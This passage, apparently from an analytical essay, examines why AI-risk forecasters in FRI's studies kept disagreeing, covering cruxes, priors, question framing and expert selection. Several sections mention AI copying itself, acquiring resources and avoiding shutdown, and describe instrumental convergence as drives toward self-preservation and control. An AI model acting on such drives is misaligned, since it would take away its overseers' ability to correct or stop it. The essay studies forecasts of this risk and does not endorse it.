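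Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that nobody has shown the risk to be above 0.0125%, and that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. Placing the burden there is a judgement about fairness, not probability. People who consider a preventable extinction far worse than an unnecessary rule would place it on those who oppose the restrictions.

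## Why did months of argument not bring the two sides together?

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that two people must give an event the same probability if they started with the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes's rule, and have common knowledge of each other's estimates. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end. Forecasters who know each other's estimates and still disagree must therefore fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

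The theorem works because an estimate reveals something about the evidence behind it. Suppose Ann and Ben both start at 1%. Ann sees evidence that quadruples the odds and announces 3.9%, while Ben sees separate evidence that halves them and announces 0.5%. Each can use the announced estimate to work out how strong the other's evidence was, combine it with their own, and arrive at 2.0%.

Sharing evidence would not bring Ann and Ben to the same forecast if they started from different priors. If Ann had started at 10% and Ben at 0.1%, the combined evidence would double the odds for both, taking Ann to 18.2% and Ben to 0.2%. Her odds would still be 111 times his, and the gap in percentage points would have nearly doubled.

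Participants in the XPT could read each other's forecasts and reasons, so they came fairly close to common knowledge. They are less likely to have had common priors, since they often couldn't agree on a base rate for events that have never happened. People also make mistakes when they combine probabilities. Finally, each person has to trust the other's reasoning. If Ben thinks Ann's 3.9% comes from a blunder, he can't infer anything about her evidence from it.

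### A second attempt with 22 people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes FRI's attempt to find out why the XPT participants had changed their forecasts so little. In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

FRI recruited 11 "skeptics" from the XPT participants who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI recruited the 11 "concerned" participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to give estimates above 10%. Several had strong public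 forecasting records.

FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much forecasters disagree in general. FRI designed the study to test whether such a gap would close.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below 1 million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. Participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the disagreement. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls.

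The table shows the estimates before and after, in per cent.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.0001–2 |
| Concerned | 25 | 20 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 2.4–55 |

The odds ratio between the two groups' medians fell from about 330 to about 210. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of this fall came from a drop in the concerned group's median, and the rest came from a slight rise in the skeptics' median. In the concerned group, six people lowered their estimates and nobody raised theirs. The skeptics didn't move in any clear direction. Five raised their estimates and four lowered them, and their mean fell although their median rose.

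Even when people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, it was mostly not because of the skeptics' arguments. Three of the six who did so said it was because politicians and the public were starting to pay attention to AI risk, after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. One of these three had gone from 60% to 30%. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had decided that AI might take control without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

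### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the view, held by some readers of the XPT results, that participants had debated too little or had not heard the case for AI risk from people who could make it well. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the 2023 project and the median concerned participant 31. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' accounts largely matched.

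Both groups reported, for example, that skeptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, killing everyone is very hard, and the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical. Both also reported that the concerned group thinks AI progress is fast, the problem of controlling AI is unsolved, and developers have strong incentives to be careless.

But FRI's lists of the arguments each group attributed to the other omit three points that turned out to be close to the center of the disagreement. The list of arguments attributed to the skeptics leaves out their claims that 2100 is too soon for AI to be dangerous enough to cause extinction and that there is little evidence that AI would want to harm people. The list attributed to the concerned group leaves out the first argument on that group's own list, that survival would require many things to go right. The lists only summarize short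 survey answers, and one concerned participant did praise the skeptics' point about delays. Still, each group may have been able to list most of the other's arguments without understanding them.

The two groups' preparation was also uneven. FRI gave the skeptics a reading list on AI risk, including essays by Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts who worry about AI. The concerned group had no equivalent program on the case for skepticism. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the other group, and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The report's conclusion describes the evidence against poor engagement as an explanation as "strong", up from "moderate" earlier in the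 report, but "moderate" seems about right.

### What makes a good crux?

Two people who understand each other may still disagree because they expect different things to happen in the next few years. If so, there should be a crux, a question whose answer would change their estimates of the larger risk. FRI and the participants proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. Participants forecast 33 of them, spending about ten minutes on each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions.

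For each crux, participants estimated how likely it was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated the estimate that they should hold if it didn't happen. Writing U for the catastrophe and C for the crux, a consistent forecaster's estimates satisfy

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + P(not C) × P(U if not C).

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study gives the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a certain crux has a 20% chance of happening. If the crux happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, their estimate will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, so the participant expects no change on average.

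FRI calls the average reduction in a person's uncertainty the crux's value of information. Someone who gives an event a 25% chance has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about it. Their uncertainty falls to 0.34 bits if the crux moves their forecast to 6.2%, and rises to 0.88 bits if it moves their forecast to 29.7%, which is nearer to even odds. Their average uncertainty after the crux is resolved is 0.77 bits, so the crux removes 0.04 bits, or 5% of what a perfectly reliable oracle would remove.

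This example roughly matches the study's results. The most informative question was worth 5.3% as much as the oracle's answer for the median concerned participant, and 9.5% as much for the median skeptic. These figures are probably overestimates, because choosing each person's best question from dozens of rough guesses favors guesses that happen to be too high.

For a crux to be useful, the event has to be fairly likely and has to change the forecast substantially if it happens. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. But they gave this only a 0.25% chance, so they expected the question to barely change their estimate. A low starting estimate limits every crux in this way, because someone who starts at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later rising to 1%.

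The two groups found different questions informative. For the skeptics, the most informative question was whether the median XPT superforecaster in 2030 would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question wouldn't change theirs.

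For the median person in both groups, learning whether the US economy would grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value, because such growth would not be very surprising and had no clear connection with catastrophe. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the median skeptic gave a 2% chance. But participants disagreed about how such a boom would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely because it would show that people could control powerful AI, and four thought it would make no difference.

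### Why a crux rarely closes the gap

An informative crux doesn't necessarily bring two people together. If they agree on how likely it is, they can't expect it to reduce the gap between them at all. Suppose both give the crux probability c. One person's estimate will be p₁ if it happens and p₀ if it doesn't, and the other's will be q₁ or q₀. Each person's estimates must average out to their present one, p or q, so

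c(p₁ − q₁) + (1 − c)(p₀ − q₀) = p − q.

The average future gap therefore equals the present gap as long as the same person's forecast stays higher. In the earlier example, suppose a skeptic also gives the crux a 20% chance and will stay at 0.1% whether or not it happens. The gap will be 6.1 points if the crux happens and 29.6 if it doesn't, for a weighted average of 24.9, the same as the present gap.

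If the answer could reverse the order of the two estimates, the average gap would grow. For example, one person's estimate is 20% and will move to 5% or 35% with equal probability, while the other's stays at 10%. The gap is now 10 points, but it will become either 5 or 25, an average of 15.

Two people can therefore expect a crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues give an ideal case in which Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't, but Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree about the risk only because they disagree about growth, so learning whether the growth happened would almost eliminate their disagreement.

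FRI calls the expected reduction in disagreement the "value of discrimination." The best question by this measure was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. Counting both the ten-minute and the one-hour versions, this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. No other question was the best for more than seven pairs.

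In the typical pair, FRI calls the skeptic Blake and the concerned participant Yael. The table gives their estimates as percentages.

| Person | Chance of the crux | Catastrophe, now | Catastrophe, if the crux happens | Catastrophe, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.196 |
| Yael | 31.5 | 22.9 | 30.5 | 19.4 |

FRI combined the two sides' probabilities for the crux into 22%, using the geometric mean of odds. With that weighting, the gap between the sides should shrink from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues report a 5.35% reduction, to 21.48 points. They appear to have taken that percentage from their logarithmic measure of disagreement and applied it to the gap in percentage points, which slightly overstates the change. On either measure, the best crux closes only about a twentieth of the gap.

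Yael shouldn't expect even that, because if the crux has the 31.5% chance she gives it, the gap will on average stay at 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is right, the gap will shrink to about 20.9 points on average. That is because Yael would lower her estimate if the dangerous abilities failed to appear, which Blake thinks is more likely than she does. Blake's estimate would barely change whether or not they appeared.

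Other pairs were expected to converge more. One question of this kind was expected to remove 23% of the disagreement between Flint, another skeptic, who gave a positive result a 1% chance, and Riley, a concerned participant who gave it 55%. But for some pairs the question would widen the gap, because some concerned participants would find a positive result reassuring, thinking it showed that safety tests could catch dangerous models in time.

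The question about AI safety researchers was expected to widen the gap for most pairs. Riley would drop from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, but rise to 33.8% if they didn't. The skeptic Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way and gave the researchers only a 1% chance of changing their minds. Riley and Claire's combined forecast therefore makes it very likely that Riley will move further from Claire.

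Several cruxes together could still close much more of the gap than any one does alone. FRI didn't ask how people would respond to combinations of events, and adding up the separate effects would be wrong because the events are related. For example, an AI that can copy itself is also more likely to be able to write better AI.

### Can better questions help?

FRI tested a more systematic way of finding cruxes in a project that overlapped with the adversarial collaboration. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes FRI's interviews with three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk between May 2022 and October 2023. Interviewers asked for events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would greatly change the person's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. The interviewers could then suppose that one of these events had happened and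 ask what to look for next, which produced a tree of linked questions.

The interviews led to 75 forecasting questions. Eight highly skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, estimated how much the answer to each question would change their minds. FRI compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular questions.

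The most informative question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths without an effective response. Its answer was rated 6.3% as informative as the answer to the extinction question itself. The next best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would restrict people's rights, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The best of the popular questions rated only 0.28%.

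The method is therefore much better than relying on popularity, at least for these eight forecasters, but it doesn't remove most of their uncertainty. It also measures how much individuals would learn, not how far two sides would converge. As in the adversarial collaboration, the superforecasters found concrete harms most informative, while the experts also cared about progress in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. But all the experts were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly skeptical, so the difference could come from their views on risk as much as from their training or forecasting skill.

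### Similar dangers on different schedules

The groups agreed more about the distant future than about this century. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10.

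The table gives the median chance of severe harm in each period, in per cent. Medians for separate periods need not add up to the total.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6 | 35 |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12 | 3 |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20 | 1 |
| No severe harm by 3023 | 70 | 60 |

The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the skeptics spread it over the following centuries. This difference in timing explains only part of the convergence between their forecasts. The odds ratio between the two groups' final medians was about 210 for existential catastrophe by 2100, but 6.5 for severe harm by the same date. Extending the period for severe harm to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.6, a smaller change than widening the definition made.

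The two groups agree that AI could do great harm, but they have very different harms in mind, and much of their agreement comes from the less deadly outcomes. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%, an odds ratio of about 47. The skeptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned group that human misuse of AI would make life much worse by 2100, 4% compared with 2%.

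If both groups expect powerful AI this century, they must disagree about what happens afterward. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Three skeptics said this would never happen. The skeptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to use the technology widely. They gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

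A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned how much these dates mean. An AI adviser that served people's interests might shape the future without displacing anyone, or humans might gradually turn themselves into AIs. Participants who imagined different situations could have given very different dates without disagreeing about the technology.

The two sides also disagreed about whether AI would have a reason to kill everyone. The concerned group relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all acquire resources and resist being shut down. Humanity might then die out as a side effect. Skeptics accepted that this could happen but thought nobody had shown it to be likely. They argued that deception and violence have downsides for an AI, and that AI trained on human writing might absorb human values. A concerned participant replied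 that a system can imitate human behaviour in familiar situations without having human motives, and then act quite differently in new ones.

### Different starting points

Some of these arguments stem from differences that have little to do with AI. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, so it seemed far-fetched to them that a widespread and adaptable species would go extinct within 80 years. The concerned group started from the fact that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents as they spread, usually without intending to. They reasoned that a more intelligent species might do the same to us.

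One concerned participant, whom FRI calls Teshi, thought the groups also multiplied different probabilities. Skeptics list the steps that would lead to extinction, and each additional step makes it less likely, while concerned people list the things that have to go right for humanity to survive, and each additional requirement makes extinction more likely. With five independent steps or requirements that each have a 50% chance, the first method gives a 3% chance of extinction and the second gives 97%. Both calculations are valid, so forecasters first have to decide whether extinction or survival requires every item on the list to happen.

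Skeptics were also less willing to trust arguments with many theoretical steps. They wanted evidence of AI doing something dangerous, which is why a positive result from METR would raise the median skeptic's estimate tenfold, while more theory would barely change it. Concerned participants thought base rates were a poor guide to a technology without precedent, so they had to rely on theory.

This worldview explanation accounts for the lack of movement without assuming that anyone was irrational. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that the groups began with different priors and learned little new about AI from reading each other's comments. Aumann's theorem assumes shared priors, so it does not imply that these groups should have agreed. They also trusted each other's reasoning little, so an opponent's estimate was weak evidence to them.

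This explanation is hard to test, however, because FRI inferred the worldviews from what participants wrote about AI. It didn't measure how much they trusted theoretical arguments on other subjects. Anyone who gives a low estimate of AI risk is likely to complain that the arguments for it are speculative, even if they reached their estimate for other reasons.

### Looking for confirmation

In their 2025 article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation, which is that people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when there is little risk of embarrassment. That risk is low for forecasts about 2100 because forecasters won't soon find out whether they were right, a problem that *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* called "slow accuracy feedback" before the tournament began.

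People who strongly believed in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future, but not for the near future. They also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. One would expect both findings if people keep their forecasts sensible when those forecasts can be checked, and assume that others see the world as they do.

But unbiased people could produce the same pattern. Someone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s could reasonably make extreme forecasts for 2100 but not for 2024. A forecaster may overestimate other people's concern only because they spend most of their time with colleagues who share it.

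The explanation should also apply to both sides. A skeptic who says 0.0001% is just as safe from embarrassment as a concerned expert who says 50%, and the skeptic's estimate is more extreme on a logarithmic scale. The skeptics' long hours of work don't rule out bias, since people can spend 80 hours finding reasons to keep their original opinion. Each group was especially interested in whether its own side would change its mind. That fits this explanation, but it also fits the more charitable one that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer, which is that people whose reasoning you trust have probably learned something important if they change their minds.

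### How to tell the explanations apart

If the worldview explanation is right, the same people should also disagree about subjects other than AI. Researchers could ask forecasters how much they trust a range of theoretical arguments, on topics where they have no strong opinion, and then see whether their answers predict their estimates of AI risk. They could also check whether people who trust these arguments make different short-run forecasts, and whether those forecasts are more or less accurate. FRI has proposed similar studies, including a repeat of the collaboration on a different subject.

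If people are instead seeking confirmation, the timing of feedback should affect their estimates even when the subject stays the same. Researchers could test this by randomly telling some forecasters that a panel would publicly review their reasoning next month and telling others that nobody would ever check it. Less extreme estimates from the first group would support the confirmation explanation, although those forecasters might also be trying to please the panel.

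A more direct test would ask some forecasters from both sides to judge the methods of a study on AI behaviour before learning its results. Others would judge the same study with results included; half would see results that suggest danger and half would see results that suggest safety. People with different worldviews might judge the methods differently, but their judgement shouldn't depend on the results. Someone looking for confirmation would find more faults when the results were unwelcome.

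Another test will be possible at the end of 2030. Participants have already recorded how they would respond to each crux, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking whether they update as they said they would. The median concerned participant should move from 25% to about 22.8% if the METR question resolves negatively, and the median skeptic should move from 0.1% to 1% if it resolves positively.

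People may fail to do this because they are poor at predicting their own reactions, rather than because they are biased. Participants in the concerned group often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously. The group also estimated the risk if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events. Its median estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought, but 17% when FRI asked a version of the question that called for an hour's work.

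Comparing people's responses to welcome and unwelcome results is therefore more informative. People who misjudge their own reactions should fail to update as predicted about equally often for both kinds of result. People looking for confirmation should update as predicted when the result supports their view and find a reason not to when it doesn't. The 2023 study is too small to show this difference clearly. It had only 11 people in each group, and the concerned participants predicted a fall of about two percentage points, while their final estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%. Researchers would need to record predicted updates from hundreds of forecasters before the results are known.

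## How much of the spread comes from the way questions are asked and who answers them?

The wording of a question can change estimates of extinction risk by a factor of more than a million. FRI surveyed educated members of the public alongside the XPT and asked how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median was 1 in 30 million. If experts and superforecasters were equally sensitive to wording, their forecasts would be weak evidence of the true level of risk.

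The Forecasting Research Institute had changed both the format and the examples at once, and commenters on its announcement disagreed about which change mattered. One pointed out that people mostly meet odds in connection with unlikely events, such as winning the lottery, and percentages in connection with elections, so the format itself is a clue to how small the answer should be. Another thought the rare examples had caused most of the difference. He proposed separating the two effects by showing some people percentages for rare events (a newborn has a 0.00001% chance of becoming US president) and others odds for common ones (a die has a 1 in 6 chance of landing on 5).

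FRI reported this effect only for the public. One of its employees personally expected it to be weaker among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had opinions about the risk and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that a weaker effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold instead of a millionfold, their 0.38% for AI extinction would become about 1 in 260,000.

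But everyone in the tournament answered the same questions, so their wording or format can explain the ratio between the AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates only if it affected one group more than the other. If a different format had divided every estimate by 100, the median for AI extinction would have been 0.03% for the experts and 0.0038% for the superforecasters. The gap in percentage points would have almost vanished, but the experts' median would still have been about eight times as high.

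Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, might contribute to the spread. FRI showed participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The AI experts' median of 3% is close enough to that to suggest anchoring. But the superforecasters saw the same list, so they would have to be much better at resisting it for anchoring to explain the gap between the groups. Answering in percentages also didn't stop people from giving tiny estimates, since about one participant in 20 gave AI extinction a nonzero probability of 0.0001% or lower.

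### Judging very small probabilities

In a post about plans for research after the XPT, FRI and Avital Morris explain that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if its probability were zero, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. This could make people with the same evidence disagree. In the year before the tournament, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on existential risks, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The experts' estimates may have been higher partly because they had spent more time imagining disasters.

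The adversarial collaboration gives some evidence against this, since its skeptics spent weeks on the subject and their median estimate barely rose.

FRI planned to study the problem directly by paying top forecasters to judge very small probabilities. It would check whether their answers contradicted each other and measure their accuracy in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities. It was also trying out comparisons, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. Readers suggested asking for the order of magnitude first, or showing people what their answers imply. For example, someone who puts extinction from all pathogens at 1% and from natural ones at 0.8% would be shown that they have attributed 80% of the risk to natural pathogens.

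Forecasters may not be able to tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. Some advocates of precaution argue that if they can't, governments should treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. A reader of the plans thought that most mistakes are overestimates, because people rarely think about one-in-100-million events and use 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely. If so, the published answers understate how far apart the most skeptical forecasters are.

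Answers of exactly zero cause a different problem, because zero has no logarithm. Without the seven zeros, the XPT estimates of AI extinction have a standard deviation of about 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of 50. If the other answers centre on 1%, replacing the zeros with one in a million raises the standard deviation to 1.85, a factor of about 70, and replacing them with one in a trillion raises it to 2.6, a factor of more than 400. For nuclear extinction, 10 of 161 answers were zero, so if the zeros count, the 5th percentile is zero and the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th is infinite. The medians hardly change in either case.

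Rounding matters much less. If everyone rounded their estimate of AI extinction to the nearest power of ten, the rounding errors would account for about 3% of the variance on the logarithmic scale. Rounding may matter more where a survey makes small numbers awkward to enter. AI Impacts' 2022 survey required researchers to divide 100% among several outcomes of human-level AI, so anyone who thought one of them had a one-in-a-million chance had to enter 0.0001% and make the other answers add up to 99.9999%. Many people would find it easier to enter 0% or 1%.

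### Do people answer the question as defined?

People who agree about a risk can still give different estimates if they define it differently, but people don't always pay attention to definitions. In the 2024 nuclear study, the superforecasters' median implied about the same annual risk of 10 million deaths as the XPT superforecasters' median had implied for 800 million. Surveys of people who work on AI risk have a similar problem. At the Summit on Existential Security, the median estimate among 59 respondents was a 25% chance of human extinction by 2100. In 2021, the median estimate among 44 people working on long-term AI risk was a 30% chance that AI would make the future drastically less valuable by not doing what people intended. Humanity could lose much of its potential without dying out, so the 30% figure might have been far higher. At least one later list of estimates presented it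 as a probability of extinction.

People seem to notice definitions more when they see several side by side. The adversarial collaboration asked the same participants about existential catastrophe and about a broader category of severe harm. The skeptics' median was 63 times as high for severe harm as for existential catastrophe, while the concerned group's was less than twice as high. The gap between the groups therefore depends on which outcome the researchers ask about.

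Everyone in a single study works from the same definition. People can still disagree because they read it carelessly or fill in missing details differently, but definitions explain differences between studies better than they explain the huge spread inside the XPT.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Small disagreements about each step of an argument can add up to a very large one about the conclusion. Suppose one forecaster gives each of Carlsmith's six premises a 40% chance and another gives each 80%. Their estimates of catastrophe are

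0.4⁶ = 0.4% and 0.8⁶ = 26%.

A twofold difference at each step has become a 64-fold difference overall. The disagreement can still be real, because someone who doubts every step has good reason to doubt the conclusion. But if people's answers to each step are partly guesses, multiplying them also magnifies the errors.

Multiplying premises widens the spread more when the same people give high answers throughout. Suppose half of a group says 40% and half says 80% on each of six premises. If each person's answers are unrelated to one another, most people give a mixture, and only one in 64 says 80% every time and reaches an overall estimate of 26%. The standard deviation of the overall estimates is then a factor of 2.3. If the same half says 80% every time, it is a factor of 8. That is still well below the factor of 50 in the XPT, and would account for only 28% of the variance there. Many XPT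 participants probably didn't reason this way. One recalled that about an eighth of their group had used Carlsmith's steps with their own numbers.

Critics object that this method makes risks look too small, partly because the steps may be correlated. A forecaster might think it equally likely that all six premises have a 40% chance or that all six have an 80% chance. If they write 60% for each premise and multiply, they get 4.7%. The correct answer is 13%, the average of the 0.4% and 26% that the two cases give. To get 13% by multiplying, they would have to treat each premise that holds as evidence for the 80% case, raising their answers from 60% for the first premise to 79% for the sixth. People are asked to judge each of Carlsmith's premises assuming that the earlier ones are true, but they can easily forget to update.

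A chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's, for example, leaves out deliberate misuse of AI, so its product isn't a forecast of AI catastrophe in general.

The method can also exaggerate risk. An XPT participant suspected that people can't properly imagine each step and drift towards 50% when they are unsure. If the right probability for each of six steps is 10% and someone says 30% for each, their final answer is 729 times too high. Multiplication therefore has no consistent bias, but people who multiply can reach very different figures from people who estimate the total directly. The Good Judgment superforecaster's two methods gave 15% and 0.4%, which differ by a factor of 38.

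### Who becomes an expert on extinction?

People who worry about a risk are more likely to study it, so specialists may have been more worried than average before they began studying it. FRI looked for experts at organisations working on existential risk, university departments and research labs, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. It chose 80 from hundreds of applicants. About 42% of these experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

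The difference in attendance alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups. Suppose people who have attended a meetup give estimates ten times as high, on average, as people who haven't. The share of attendees was 33 percentage points higher among the experts, so their geometric mean would be 10^0.33 times the superforecasters', or about twice as high. To produce the eightfold gap on AI extinction, attendees' estimates would have to be about 500 times as high as other people's. This calculation assumes that AI experts attended as often as experts in general, and attendance is only a crude sign of someone's views. Still, in the Samotsvety team, the forecasters who had been less involved in effective altruism gave odds of an AI takeover half as high as the whole team's.

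Chance differences between samples can't easily explain the gap either. For extinction from all causes, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the median was about twice the lower end for superforecasters and about three times for experts. These intervals show how much the medians might change with other participants of the same kind, but not how they might have differed if FRI had recruited differently.

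High estimates among specialists may reflect bias, but people may also take up the work after the arguments convince them. Researchers would have to follow people from before they begin studying the subject to separate the two explanations.

Superforecasters could be biased in the opposite direction. They earned the title on questions where the status quo often held for a few months, which may favour people who expect little to change. They may also have known little about AI. McCluskey, who was more worried than most superforecasters, recalled that many of his colleagues dismissed recent progress as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. But he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as they did. Ignorance doesn't fully explain the low estimates, since the superforecasters Good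 Judgment classified as AI experts gave both the lowest and the highest estimates in their group.

### What AI researchers know about AI safety

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI researchers who know less about safety research are less worried. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of those he contacted had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

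Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. About a third had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it, and 63% said the same of instrumental convergence. Another 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, which Field mistakenly reports as the share who had heard of it.

People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those who knew about scalable oversight (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

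However, the correlation is weak, with familiarity with instrumental convergence accounting for only about 5% of the variation in whether people think the risks are overstated. Most of that may come from the few safety researchers, because they disagreed with the statement much more strongly than everyone else. If being a safety researcher has a correlation of 0.5 with familiarity, this small group would produce an overall correlation of about −0.2 even if familiarity and agreement with the statement were unrelated among the other respondents.

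The direction of cause is also unclear, since worried people have more reason to read about safety. People can also accept an idea from the safety literature without knowing its name. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but about half agreed with something close to what it predicts, that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Field also ran a small experiment to test whether knowledge changes minds. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to show that the readings had an effect. The test was weak because the readings took only a few minutes and only 87 people got past this stage.

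Field's survey had a response rate of about 10%, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Field didn't ask for probabilities, so his results can't show how much of the spread in risk estimates comes from unfamiliarity, but they do show that "AI expert" covers people with very different knowledge. The more worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

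### Complaints about the tournament

Several XPT participants complained afterwards about the quality of the debate. One said that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. Another remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and a forecast that fewer than 100 people would be born in the future. Others blamed the format. By the time the experts and superforecasters met, they had been working for months, and FRI no longer required them to post. One participant had wanted video calls, because he couldn't remember a comment thread ever changing his mind on such a complex subject. But another participant thought most of the best discussions came in the later stages.

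Drop-out probably explains little of the gap between experts and superforecasters, although about 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who left were mainly skeptics, the remaining ones would look more worried than the original group, and the gap should have widened during the tournament. FRI and Morris report that participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The drop-out data don't cover people who never applied.

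In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger answered the complaint about poor engagement by citing the adversarial collaboration, where people spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and still hardly converged. He said critics can always ask for more time, but he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. FRI also planned stricter debates in which each side would have to show that it understood an argument before answering it.

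Karger's reply addresses why the groups didn't converge, but careless answers could also have scattered the estimates within each group. Here too, the adversarial collaboration suggests carelessness isn't the main cause. FRI chose its skeptics partly for the quality of their explanations, yet after eight weeks their estimates still differed from one another by a factor of 20,000.

The Unjournal, which commissions and publishes expert evaluations of research, released two evaluations of the tournament's working paper in the summer of 2024, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). It later asked the AI model Claude to compare them with the version that Karger and colleagues published in a journal in 2025. The resulting *Deep Analysis* covers data sharing, question framing and the choice of experts. According to The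 Unjournal's summary, some revisions may have followed the evaluators' suggestions, but the final article lacked some of the further statistical tests they wanted. Nobody has verified the comparison, and The Unjournal acknowledged that the evaluators or Claude might be wrong.

### Would the same problems affect economic forecasts?

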